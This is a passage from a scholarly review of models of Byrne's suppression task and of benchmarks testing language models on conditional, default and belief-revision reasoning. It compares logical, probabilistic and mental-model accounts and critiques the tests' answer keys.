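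They count a model as agreeing with the data if it makes a conclusion definite when more than 90 per cent of people drew it, and otherwise makes both the conclusion and its negation plausible. In the later experiment 88 per cent of people drew the modus ponens conclusion, so by this rule it and its negation should both be plausible, but the model makes the conclusion definite. The model also does not explain why 22 per cent of people in that experiment denied the antecedent after reading about the textbook.

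The modeller also has to classify each condition as sufficient or necessary. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas's website COGNICA answers "maybe" to the problem about the student's essay and the library's hours. But the user must enter sufficient conditions with "whenever" and necessary ones with "when", so the user has already done the part of the reasoning that requires knowledge of libraries.

### A program that produces percentages

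Dietz, in *Argumentation-based Reasoning guided by Chunk Activation in ACT-R*, turned the theory into programs that predict how often people draw each inference. ACT-R is a general computer model of human memory and thought. Arguments are items in its memory, and reading a sentence makes related items easier to retrieve. One program reads all the sentences before it starts reasoning. The other can reread them while it reasons, and may either answer with the first argument it retrieves or look for a counterargument. Dietz ran each program 100 times on every problem. The table shows how often each program drew each inference, with the first program's figures first.

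| Conditionals | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 98 / 90 | 95 / 90 | 46 / 31 | 47 / 31 |
| Essay and textbook | 98 / 90 | 99 / 89 | 4 / 10 | 5 / 10 |
| Essay and open library | 52 / 37 | 54 / 37 | 72 / 64 | 73 / 65 |

Both programs differ from Byrne's figures by about 9 points on average, which is less than the repeat of the experiment did. Their largest error is on affirming the consequent with one conditional, where Byrne found 71 per cent. In every row, each program gives almost the same figure for the two invalid inferences, but people's figures were not always so close. Dietz thinks further tuning could produce a near-perfect fit but that this might be less interesting, which seems right with only twelve numbers to match. The programs also start with the arguments already in memory and, as Dietz notes,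 cannot construct them.

### Closed-world models

In *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005), Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that a hearer first works out an interpretation on which everything the speaker has said is true, and then draws conclusions from it. They write conditionals as rules with an abnormality condition, like the program for the library story. They argue that finer data are needed to show which interpretations people use, since different participants may settle on different ones. They also run the logic on a simple network in which reasoning forwards from p is easier than reasoning backwards from q, which might help explain why people find modus ponens easier than modus tollens.

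Dietz, Hölldobler and Ragni (2012), in *A Computational Logic Approach to the Suppression Task*, found errors in the mathematics of Stenning and van Lambalgen's approach and proposed a repair. Both versions allow statements to be true, false or unknown. In the logic that Stenning and van Lambalgen used, a rule is unknown when both of its sides are unknown, so an interpretation that leaves both sides unknown does not satisfy the rule. One of Stenning and van Lambalgen's claimed results is false for this reason. Dietz and colleagues switched to a logic of Jan Łukasiewicz's in which such a rule is true.

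They also weakened the closed-world assumption. A statement that no rule mentions as a conclusion stays unknown instead of becoming false, and they call this weak completion. For the student with an essay and the library's hours, the rules are:

- She studies late if she has an essay and nothing prevents her.
- She studies late if the library is open and she does not lack a reason to go.
- Something prevents her if the library is not open.
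- She lacks a reason to go if she has no essay.
- She has an essay.

The computation starts with everything unknown. The last rule makes "she has an essay" true, so "she lacks a reason to go" becomes false. No rule determines whether the library is open, so it remains unknown whether something prevents her and whether she studies late. The model therefore predicts the answer that she may or may not study late. Full completion would instead make "the library is open" false and predict that she will not study late.

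Inferences from q or not-q need an extra mechanism. The model treats "she is studying late" as an observation and looks for minimal sets of facts that would explain it. When the premises mention both an essay and a textbook, there are two possible explanations, that she has an essay or that she has a textbook. A bold reasoner would conclude that she has an essay, and a cautious one would conclude nothing. In *Humans Reason Skeptically*, Bhadra, Hamada and colleagues choose the cautious version because only 13 per cent of Byrne's participants concluded that she has an essay.

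In Byrne's experiment, weak completion gives the majority's answer in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is denying the antecedent with one conditional, which the model allows but 46 per cent of people accepted. In the later experiment, it matches the majority in only nine cases. It differs on modus ponens with an additional condition, which 60 per cent accepted, and on two cases of denying the antecedent, which 49 per cent accepted. A model of one average reasoner disagrees with about half of people whenever opinion is nearly even, whichever answer it gives.

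Dietz and colleagues also used the data to choose their model. They reject full completion because it predicts that people will deny the antecedent when the textbook is mentioned, which only 4 per cent did, and they reject bold explanation because of the results for affirming the consequent. They are open about having tried these alternatives, and say that the case for caution is weaker for modus tollens with an additional condition, since Byrne did not report the other answers. But because they used the data to choose the model, its agreement with the same twelve results is weak evidence for it.

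Chiaki Sakama's *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* uses logic programs with a different repair. An ordinary program draws modus ponens from the rule "library if essay" but not the other three inferences. Sakama therefore adds rules for them:

- For modus tollens, "no essay if no library".
- For affirming the consequent, "essay if library".
- For denying the antecedent, "no library if no essay".

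When a second conditional adds a textbook as another reason to be in the library, the program combines the two reasons. The rule for affirming the consequent becomes "essay or textbook if library", which gives two solutions, so it no longer follows from her being in the library that she has an essay. Denying the antecedent now requires that she has neither an essay nor a textbook. Both invalid inferences disappear and both valid ones remain, as in Byrne's experiment.

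This method cannot suppress modus ponens, because every completed program keeps the original rule. To get suppression, Sakama replaces the rule with "library if essay and open". The conclusion that she studies late then no longer follows, because the program does not include the fact that the library is open. So although the system is designed for non-monotonic reasoning, the suppression of modus ponens comes from rewriting a premise. Sakama takes the idea from Byrne, who suggested that people often leave out of a conditional what they take for granted.

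### Probabilities

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater use a conditional probability to represent how readily people accept each inference. It is the probability of q given p for modus ponens, of not-p given not-q for modus tollens, of p given q for affirming the consequent, and of not-q given not-p for denying the antecedent.

A made-up example shows what this implies. A reader who knows only the essay conditional imagines 100 evenings. The student has an essay on 50 of them and studies late in the library on 45 of those. On the other 50 she studies there 15 times. When the library's hours come up, the reader supposes that it would have been closed on a third of the evenings when she would have gone, so she studies late on 30 evenings with an essay and 10 without. If the textbook comes up instead, she studies late on 45 evenings with an essay and 35 without. The probabilities, in per cent, are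 then:

| Conditionals | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 90 | 88 | 75 | 70 |
| Essay and open library | 60 | 67 | 75 | 80 |
| Essay and textbook | 90 | 75 | 56 | 30 |

Much of Byrne's pattern appears without any rule about suppression. The additional condition lowers both valid inferences, modus ponens and modus tollens, and raises denying the antecedent, which also rose in Byrne's experiment. Affirming the consequent stays the same because the closures remove a third of the library evenings with an essay and a third of those without one.

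In the model, the textbook lowers modus tollens from 88 to 75 per cent, but neither experiment found such a drop. Other numbers would also produce a drop, as long as essays are as common as before and she is as likely as before to study late when she has one, because more visits without an essay make an essay more likely on the evenings when she stays away. The modeller can return modus tollens to 88 per cent by adding the assumption that the textbook also brings her in on three of the five evenings when an essay alone did not.

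It is less clear why one person's probability for a conclusion should equal the share of people who draw it. If every participant thought it 60 per cent likely that she would study late, they might all reasonably answer "she may or may not", and nobody would draw the inference. To get a share of 60 per cent, we have to assume either that people answer in proportion to their confidence, or that confidence varies between people and those above some threshold say yes. Neth and Beller's results suggest that the two figures do not match directly. Their volunteers put the probability of q given p at 53 per cent on average, but drew the inference in 93 per cent of their answers to the modus ponens problems.

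### Keeping modus ponens valid

Byrne's own explanation uses mental models, the possibilities that people imagine when they understand a sentence, and does not need a mental rule for modus ponens. People accept a conclusion if they can find no possibility in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If an essay and a textbook are separate reasons to be in the library, someone can imagine a student who is there with only a textbook, which is a counterexample to affirming the consequent. If people think about the library's hours, they can imagine a student who has an essay but finds the doors locked, which is a counterexample to modus ponens.

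Guy Politzer and Martin Braine, who defended the theory of mental rules known as mental logic, replied to Byrne's argument from suppression in 1991. They argued that the extra conditional makes people doubt the essay conditional, and people who doubt a premise may refuse the conclusion whether or not they have the rule. Chan and Chua's account, based on how salient readers find each premise, is also compatible with people having the rule. Both accounts fit Bonnefon and Hilton's finding that most of the loss of confidence came from people who thought the speaker was conveying doubt.

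Cariani and Rips give the most detailed version of the idea that new sentences make more situations relevant. In their example, the reader goes through three premises in order: if it was raining, Alicia got wet; if she remembered her umbrella, she did not get wet; it was raining.

1. The sentence about rain calls up typical situations, in which Alicia has no umbrella. It removes those in which it rained and she stayed dry.
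2. The sentence about the umbrella makes no sense unless she might have remembered it. The reader adds such situations, including some in which it rained and she stayed dry, and removes those in which she got wet despite the umbrella.
3. The last sentence removes the situations without rain.

In the situations that are left, Alicia either remembered her umbrella and stayed dry or forgot it and got wet. So "Alicia got wet" does not follow, but "either she remembered her umbrella or she got wet" does. Byrne's wording, "if the library stays open", works in much the same way, because a speaker who says this suggests that the library might close.

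Cariani and Rips tested the prediction on 31 students, who judged twelve such stories. The students accepted modus ponens in 99 per cent of cases when there was no sentence about the umbrella, and in 35 per cent when there was. With that sentence included, they still accepted the "either ... or" conclusion in 91 per cent of cases. They accepted "Alicia got wet" least often, in 20 per cent of cases, when the second conditional began "if it was raining and Alicia remembered her umbrella", which states the exception explicitly.

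The 91 per cent figure bears on the mental-logic reply. If people had rejected the conditional about rain, they would have had no reason to think that Alicia either had her umbrella or got wet. They still used the conditional for the case in which she forgot her umbrella. So outright disbelief can't fully explain their answers, although doubt about whether the conditional covers every case still can.

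The umbrella example is also a useful test for the other models. On a natural encoding in weak completion, remembering the umbrella makes the situation abnormal. Nobody has said whether she remembered it, so both that and whether she got wet are unknown. In Łukasiewicz's logic "unknown or unknown" is unknown, so the model predicts that people will refuse the conclusion that nearly all of them accepted. A modeller can fix this by requiring that she either remembered the umbrella or did not, which makes the program consider each case in turn. Bhadra and colleagues use this method for a puzzle in which Antonia, who wears a red hat, is looking at Berta, and Berta is looking at Cleopatra, who has no hat. Someone in a red hat must be looking at someone without one, whether or not Berta has one.

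Byrne's second experiment is less useful for choosing between the theories. When participants read both that the student had an essay and that the library stayed open, all of them made the modus ponens inference. Cariani and Rips count this in favour of their theory, but Cognitive Argumentation and weak completion predict it too.

The context theory also has unresolved problems. If readers learn that it was raining before they read the conditional, the conditional should bring back situations without rain, and "Alicia got wet" should no longer follow. But people accept modus ponens just as readily in that order. Cariani and Rips reply that the conditional's effect comes from reasoning about why someone would say "if", which does not work mechanically. They explain the third of answers that still accepted modus ponens by supposing that people differ about which situations are typical. This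 may well be true, but they did not measure typicality separately.

### The models side by side

All of these models allow modus ponens when there is a single conditional. They differ more in how they treat a further condition and in how much the modeller can adjust.

| Model | Valid inferences with an additional condition | Invalid inferences with an alternative condition | Shares or majorities | Fitted to the data or left open |
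|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Argumentation | Only plausible; modus tollens requires a search for explanations | Only plausible | Near-unanimity or a split; the ACT-R programs give shares | The 90 per cent rule, the search for explanations, how people read each condition |
| Weak completion | Neither follows | Neither follows | One answer for an average reasoner | Weak completion, cautious explanation |
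| Answer set programming | Neither follows after "open" enters the rule | Neither follows | One answer | The rewritten rule, which extra rules people use |
| Probabilistic | Both become less probable | Both become less probable | Shares, if people answer in proportion to probability | The probabilities |
| Mental models | People think of a counterexample | People think of a counterexample | Majorities | Which possibilities come to mind |
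| Mental logic | Valid, but people doubt a premise | No rule supports them | Majorities | Which premises people doubt |
| Context | Neither follows once more situations are relevant | Covered by an extension of the theory | Majorities | Which situations are typical |

### Does suppression refute monotonic logic?

Cariani and Rips hold that mentioning the library's hours changes which situations the essay conditional covers. If they are right, Byrne's groups reasoned from different premises, and their answers are not evidence against a monotonic logic.

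Weak completion itself shows how far this reply goes. If we substitute the rules about what prevents her and whether she has a reason to go into the rules about studying late, the three sets of conditionals reduce to these sentences:

- Essay only: she studies late if and only if she has an essay.
- Essay and textbook: she studies late if and only if she has an essay or a textbook.
- Essay and open library: she studies late if and only if she has an essay and the library is open.

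Classical logic, applied to these sentences, gives the same answers as weak completion in all twelve cases. For example, the last sentence and "she has an essay" do not imply that she studies late, while the last sentence and "she has no essay" imply that she doesn't. So Byrne's results cannot distinguish a model built on non-monotonic logic from a classical model with the right interpretations.

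Defenders of non-monotonic logic can answer that people must somehow get from the words to an interpretation, and that this step is non-monotonic. Someone who hears only the essay conditional assumes that nothing else matters, then drops that assumption after hearing one more sentence. This is correct, and it also applies to Cariani and Rips. Their notion of validity is monotonic, but the reader in their theory begins by ignoring umbrellas and stops ignoring them when somebody mentions one. The dispute is therefore partly about which steps belong to understanding a sentence and which to reasoning from it. Stenning and van Lambalgen treat the non-monotonic logic as part of understanding.

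It is still an empirical question whether people who withdraw the conclusion keep the essay conditional as it was. An experiment could test this using Adams's idea of a bet. Participants read the essay conditional and the fact that she has an essay, and say what follows. A computer then picks another conditional at random from a list while they watch, so that they don't take a mention of the library's hours as a hint that it may be closed. They answer again. Finally, they learn that somebody bet at the start that if she had an essay, she would study late in the library. She did have one, but the library was closed and she went home. Participants say whether the bet is lost or called off, and whether they would make the same bet for another evening.

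Participants who now understand the conditional as "if she has an essay and the library is open" should call the bet off, because its antecedent was false. Those who have kept it as a default with an exception should say that the bet is lost but be willing to make it again. Those who have stopped believing it should say that the bet is lost and refuse to repeat it. Some people will call off the bet simply because that seems fair, so participants who withdrew the conclusion should be compared with those who did not. If people withdraw the conclusion because their premises have changed, those who withdrew it should call off the bet more often.

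## Tests of language models on default and conditional reasoning

A language model learns how to use "if" and "normally" from text, not from programmed rules, so its answers could follow textbook logic, everyday habits of reasoning, or neither. To find out which, researchers give it premises and a question in a single prompt and compare its reply with an answer key.

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested whether models could tell valid from invalid inferences with words such as "if". According to Orth, Mondorf and Plank's *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2026), the models often failed to recognise invalid inferences but did better when prompted to reason step by step. In *Are LLMs Classical or Nonmonotonic Reasoners?* (2024), Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova studied generics,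 which are generalisations such as "birds fly" that contain no word like "all" or "most". Models often kept accepting a generic after seeing exceptions to it, which is roughly how a default should behave.

### Twenty default patterns

Kirkpatrick and Sterken adapted the design of Holliday and colleagues to defaults. These are three of their 20 patterns:

- Defeasible modus tollens: Adults have driving licences. Mary doesn't have one. So Mary isn't an adult.
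- Independence: Dogs are hairy, and dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. So Fido is hairy.
- Basic default reasoning: Heavy blocks are on the table. Blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. So B is on the table.

A typical prompt gives the premises, asks whether we can "defeasibly infer" the conclusion and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". Each pattern has 20 such questions, and a matching set uses invented words such as "zarpies". Models' answers to the two sets were closely correlated (0.95), so the models were probably not relying on knowledge about dogs or birds.

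An answer counts as right if it agrees with expert opinion reported in the literature on non-monotonic logic. The main score covers 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken regard as uncontroversial, including the three above. But System P does not allow the inference about Mary. System Z does not allow the one about Fido, for the same reason that it does not settle whether penguins have wings. Answering "no" about Mary may be sensible, because reversing a default can mislead, as with men and beards.

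The 28 models came from the Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Gemma 2, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Yi families. The newest, a version of GPT-4o, dates from August 2024. The table shows some of the scores and how they changed with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Change with chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|
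| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | −11.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0 | +5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 80.1 | −4.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 79.9 | −41.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1 | −41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 48.0 | −1.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5 | +62.8 |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken give 50 per cent as the score for guessing. But the right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80 per cent. A score near 80 is therefore weak evidence of skill, while one above 90 means the model also rejected most of the bad inferences.

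Among the 18 models that scored above 75 per cent, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score by 11.14 points on average. Three older models, the two Llama 2 models in the table and Yi Chat 34B, account for more than half of the total drop. Without them the average drop is 5.6 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both versions of GPT-4o lost almost nothing or improved. The result therefore does not show that step-by-step reasoning harms default reasoning in general, and it provides little evidence about newer models that reason at length before they answer.

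Kirkpatrick and Sterken examined the wrong answers of three models. In some, the models treated a generic as a claim about every case or insisted on deductive proof. In others, they rejected a generic because it might not be true of most cases. Rejecting a generic for that reason is an error according to the expert key, but anyone who agrees with Adams that a conditional deserves acceptance when it is probable enough would also want to know the frequencies.

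### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

For eight of the patterns, Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked three versions of each question. The first was whether the conclusion follows defeasibly from the generic, and the right answer was normally "yes". The second was whether it follows deductively, and the right answer was "no", because generics allow exceptions. The third was whether it follows deductively when an "all" sentence replaces the generic, and the right answer was "yes".

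For defeasible modus ponens, as in "birds fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies", the models answered "yes" to the three questions about 80, 75 and 75 per cent of the time, so on average they hardly distinguished between them. Models that did better on the defeasible version tended to do worse on the deductive version with a generic (correlation −0.68). They may have read "birds fly" as "all birds fly", read "deductively follow" as "reasonably follow", or tended to agree whatever the question. The results do not show which explanation is right.

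In the "all" versions, the premises can contradict each other, as when all heavy blocks are on the table, A is heavy and A is not on the table. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the right answer to whether B is on the table is "yes", but the models gave it only 30 per cent of the time. They gave it 7 per cent of the time when the premises stated outright that the expected conclusion was false. These low scores are poor evidence that models misunderstand "all", because many people would also refuse to draw a conclusion from premises that cannot all be true.

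### What counts as support for a default

Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, instead asked models whether a further fact makes a default conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. Their 94,671 questions use 8,726 generics about animals. In one example, the premises that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat lead to the conclusion that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The table shows five kinds of further fact, the dataset's answer for each, and how often two of the twelve models gave that answer.

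| Further fact | Answer in the key | Llama 3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 99.9 | 0.8 |
| Koalas are not cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 93.6 | 0 |
| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | Less likely | 94.2 | 98.6 |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | No impact | 0 | 100 |
| Cats sleep in beds | No impact | 2.1 | 94.3 |

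The other models were Llama 2 and 3.1, Mistral, Mixtral, Starling, Zephyr, Hermes, Wizard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No model did well on every kind of question. Llama 3 answered 89 per cent of the questions correctly despite almost never recognising an irrelevant fact, because few questions in the full set contain one. Allaway and McKeown therefore also report macro F1, a score that gives the three possible answers equal weight. Llama 3 had the highest, at 0.64 out of 1, and GPT-4o had 0.40. Allaway and McKeown tested the GPT models on a smaller set with only 200 generics.

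GPT-4o scored near zero on the leopard questions, but this does not look like a failure of logic. The premises already state that cats sleep in trees, so a reasoner who accepts them might say that evidence about leopards changes nothing. The answer key instead follows psychological research on which evidence people find convincing. Allaway and McKeown had people answer 390 of the questions, and 79 per cent of their answers matched the key. When the researchers left out questions of the koala and cheetah kinds, the match rose to 96 per cent, so people do treat the leopards as support.

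On questions like the koala one, human annotators agreed with each other only half the time. One such question treated the fact that weasels eat rabbits as support for a conclusion drawn from "hawks eat rabbits". Another group of questions used moose that had lost their teeth as evidence against "moose have teeth", though many people would consider them irrelevant to other moose. On these questions, an answer marked wrong may be as sensible as one marked right.

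### Promises and pizza

A further problem is that people routinely understand more from a conditional than its words state. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 25 models with 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. The models, tested in October and November 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3.

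In one question, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn is unmown. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, it is true that Paul got €50. The expected answer is "no", because people take such a promise to mean that Paul gets the money only if he mows the lawn. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. The expected answer to whether there is pizza is "yes", since the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry. Linguists call conditionals like this second one biscuit conditionals, after an old example about biscuits on a sideboard.

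People gave the expected answer more than 88 per cent of the time for promises and 57 per cent of the time for biscuit conditionals. The models fell into two main groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, all three Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table, under which the consequent can be true or false when the antecedent is false. Eight others, including Llama 3.3, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast, read every conditional as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 therefore gave the expected answer for 97 per cent of the promises but only 17 per cent of the biscuit conditionals. A model's openness, architecture and training for reasoning did not predict how well it did, and results were very similar across the four languages.

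The scores of the truth-table group are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer for 11 per cent of the promises and 3 per cent of the biscuit conditionals. Morosi and colleagues sorted people's replies into true, false and undetermined, but they describe sorting models' replies only into true and false. If Gemini gave only those two answers, it usually said that Paul got the money and that there was no pizza, which would be bizarre. It more probably replied that Mary's words do not settle either question, and this was marked wrong. In classical logic that reply is correct, and answering "no" to the question about Paul commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

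The question is also slightly ambiguous. People could answer "no" to "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got €50?" because they think he was not paid, or only because they think her words don't show that he was. The contrast with the pizza is better evidence. The averages of 88 and 57 per cent imply that many people answered the two kinds of question differently, as the theory predicts, but almost no model did so reliably.

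### Probability and relevance

Orth and colleagues asked for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, so they could compare models with people without assuming a single right answer. They used 144 conditionals from a 2016 experiment by Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues, in which people had rated the same sentences. In some, the antecedent supports the consequent, as in "If Mark pulls the plug on his TV, then it will be turned off." In others, the antecedent counts against the consequent or is irrelevant to it. An example of an irrelevant antecedent is "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working."

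The claim that Mark's television will work if he is wearing socks is a good test because the theories disagree about it. The material conditional is true if the television works. On Adams's account, a bet on the claim would also be reasonable, because the television will very probably work whether or not Mark is wearing socks. But on a scale from 0 to 100, people gave conditionals with irrelevant antecedents an average rating of 25, compared with 69 when the antecedent supported the consequent and 24 when it counted against it. This fits the idea, which Crupi and colleagues build into their logic, that the first part of an inference should give a reason for the second.

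Orth and colleagues tested four open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. With a plain prompt, the larger Qwen model came closest to people on supporting antecedents, with an average rating of 66, while the other three averaged between 51 and 56. The larger Llama model relied mostly on probability. For irrelevant antecedents, its rating rose by about 6.5 points for each 10-point rise in conditional probability, compared with 2.1 points for the larger Qwen model. Showing the models examples or asking them to reason first did not reliably bring them closer to people.

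Language models can make the same kinds of errors as people. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on Peter Wason's selection task, in which the reasoner chooses which of four cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if p then q". The correct choices are the cards showing p and not-q. Like people, the models did better when the rule expressed a norm, such as a legal drinking age. Their mistakes were consistent with matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions.

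### Three ways to mark one reply

Answers can be graded against expert judgment, ordinary people's judgment or classical logic, and these standards often give different results. The table shows the grade a single reply to each of four of the problems would get under each standard.

| Problem | Reply | Experts | Most people | Classical logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy blocks are on the table; A and B are heavy; A is not on the table | B is on the table | Right | Right | Wrong, if the rule allows exceptions |
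| Paul gets €50 if he mows the lawn; he did not mow it | We can't tell whether he got €50 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| She has an essay; the essay conditional; the conditional about library hours | She will study late | Disputed | Wrong in Byrne's experiment, right in the repeat of 2000 | Right |
| Cats sleep in trees; a Wumox is a cat; leopards are cats that sleep in trees | The leopards make no difference to the Wumox | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

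Classical validity is the clearest of the three answer keys, but it cannot test default reasoning because it counts every default inference as a mistake. Expert opinion can test it, but the experts chose their favourite examples partly to support their own theories, and the systems in the earlier sections give different answers about Mary and Fido. The majority human answer is the natural standard for a model that has to understand what a customer means by a promise. It is a poor standard where people are easily misled, as in the selection task, and offers little guidance when their answers split 57 to 43.

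Some of the disagreement arises because questions such as "Can we infer" do not state whether a conclusion need only be reasonable or must follow without exception. A test can avoid this by asking the same model about both standards and giving credit only when both answers are right. The models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested would do badly on defeasible modus ponens under this rule. Only 25 per cent of the models' answers rejected the deductive version, so at most about a quarter of the pairs could be right.

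### Newer models and computed answers

Another way to avoid disputes about the answer key is to choose a formal system and have a program compute the answers, as several tests from 2026 do. In *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026), a model has to repair a small biological theory, sometimes by adding an exception to a rule. A checker computes what follows from the repaired theory and accepts any repair that has the required effect.

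Two of the six model deployments that Cooper and colleagues tested solved all 336 tasks with both styles of prompt. The other four failed 1,054 times, but only 36 of these failures were admissible answers that did not work. The rest broke the rules on the answer's form or hit the length limit. However, simple search programs also solved every task, because the checker accepts an exception that covers only the observed case. For example, a model told that one penguin cannot fly could exempt that penguin and still predict that the next one flies. *ABD* (2026), which tests eleven models on proposing exceptions, also reports that stronger models soon reach the ceiling if any valid exception counts, so it prefers rules that mark as few things as possible as abnormal.

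*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) used ASPIC+ to test more recent models on a harder set of problems. The 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks, such as working out which claims the grounded extension supports, or adding a rule so that a defeated claim wins. A model gets credit only if the whole answer is correct. Half of the problems rank arguments by their last link and half by their weakest link. The table gives the best result for six of the 18 models.

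| Model | All problems (%) | Last link (%) | Weakest link (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2 | 51.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3 | 37.4 | 17.2 |

Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may do better than any model in the table. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) did test GPT-5.1 in *DERELAB*, but they presented the premises one at a time. A model with a low ArgGYM score may still have been mostly right. When asked to explain why a claim is not justified, Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 94 per cent with partial credit but got only 57.5 per cent of the answers completely right. Nearly all the problems use symbols instead of English, so they test whether a model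 can apply the definitions, not whether it can tell when an everyday sentence is a default.

The older tests measure something different from ArgGYM. Deveci and colleagues ran twelve open-model configurations on LogicBench, a 2024 set of logic questions, and all of them scored between 82 and 86 per cent, although their ArgGYM scores ranged from 1 to 39 per cent. Configurations that did better on ArgGYM tended, if anything, to do slightly worse on DEFREASING. Training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems like those in ArgGYM raised its success on new ones from 20 to 53 per cent but did not change its DEFREASING score of 70 per cent.

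Computed answers still depend on the choice of standard. Switching between the last-link and weakest-link principles changed the accepted claims in 107 of the 120 theories that Deveci and colleagues used for questions about which claims are accepted. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 97 per cent of these questions right under the last-link principle and 27 per cent under the weakest-link principle. The questions for the two principles contain different problems, so the principle may not explain the whole gap. But a model that always compared the final rules, whatever its instructions, would show a similar gap. The same method would often give the right answer in a dispute about library regulations, where Modgil and Prakken report an argument for the last-link principle.

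## Tests of language models when premises are added or withdrawn

Most of the tests so far put every premise in a single prompt, so a model never had to revise its own answer. Other researchers ask a question, change the premises and ask again. A model can then fail by keeping an answer it should drop or by dropping one it should keep.

### Adding a second conditional

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test of this kind, Belief-R, modelled on Byrne's library task. A model first reads a conditional and a fact, such as the conditional about the essay and the fact that she has one to write, and chooses among the three answers that Byrne offered. A second question repeats these premises and adds another conditional. The expected answer changes to "may or may not" if the new conditional supplies an additional condition, such as the library staying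 open, but stays the same if it supplies an alternative, such as having textbooks to read.

Wilie and colleagues' test has 1,074 items in which the answer should change and 670 in which it should stay the same. Half of the items in each group start from modus ponens and half from modus tollens. GPT-4 models wrote the conditionals from a public collection of everyday causes and effects. Five people judged each modus ponens item, and Wilie and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed, about 65 per cent of the total. They gave the modus tollens items matching answers without having anyone judge them.

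The tests covered about 30 models. Most of the smaller models that could answer the first question almost never changed their answer on the second. The table shows how often five of the eight largest models gave the expected answer to the second question with a plain prompt.

| Model | Answer should change (%) | Answer should stay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17 | 87 |
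| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 55 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35 | 37 |

Wilie and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which models that are better at changing their answers are worse at keeping them. Among the large models, the evidence for this comes mainly from Mixtral, and the two scores are only weakly related across the other seven. A simpler description is that nearly all the models kept their first answer regardless of the new conditional. A model that always did so would average 50 per cent over the two kinds of item, and the best average of any large model, with any of three prompt styles, was 51.7 per cent.

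The expected change is the human majority's answer, not a logical requirement. The question was what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true, and in classical logic the original conclusion follows in all 1,744 items. A perfect classical reasoner would therefore score 0 per cent on items where the answer is expected to change and 100 per cent where it is expected to stay, which is close to Llama 3's 11 and 92. Human opinion is also less settled than the answer key implies, since Byrne's experiment and the 2000 repeat had opposite majorities on modus ponens with an additional condition. Models with low scores on the items expected to change did not answer as most annotators did, which may or may not be a fault. Low scores on the items expected to stay are faults by either standard. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed nearly half of the items in which an added alternative, such as the textbooks,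 should have made no difference.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

Sadhu and colleagues use a program to write the conversations and compute the answers, which avoids disputes about human opinion. For example, a model might be told that the Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It is then told either that the Zibber is an exception or that it has some irrelevant property, and has to answer again. Words such as "Zibber" are invented so that a model cannot rely on exceptions it already knows, such as that penguins don't fly.

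After each new fact, the program traces which rules still lead to the conclusion, and more specific information overrides more general information. One group of conversations uses chains of default rules, sometimes with two experts of unequal reliability who contradict each other. The other group uses classes that inherit properties from larger classes. The 900 conversations contain 18,390 questions, and the model must answer each with a single word or label.

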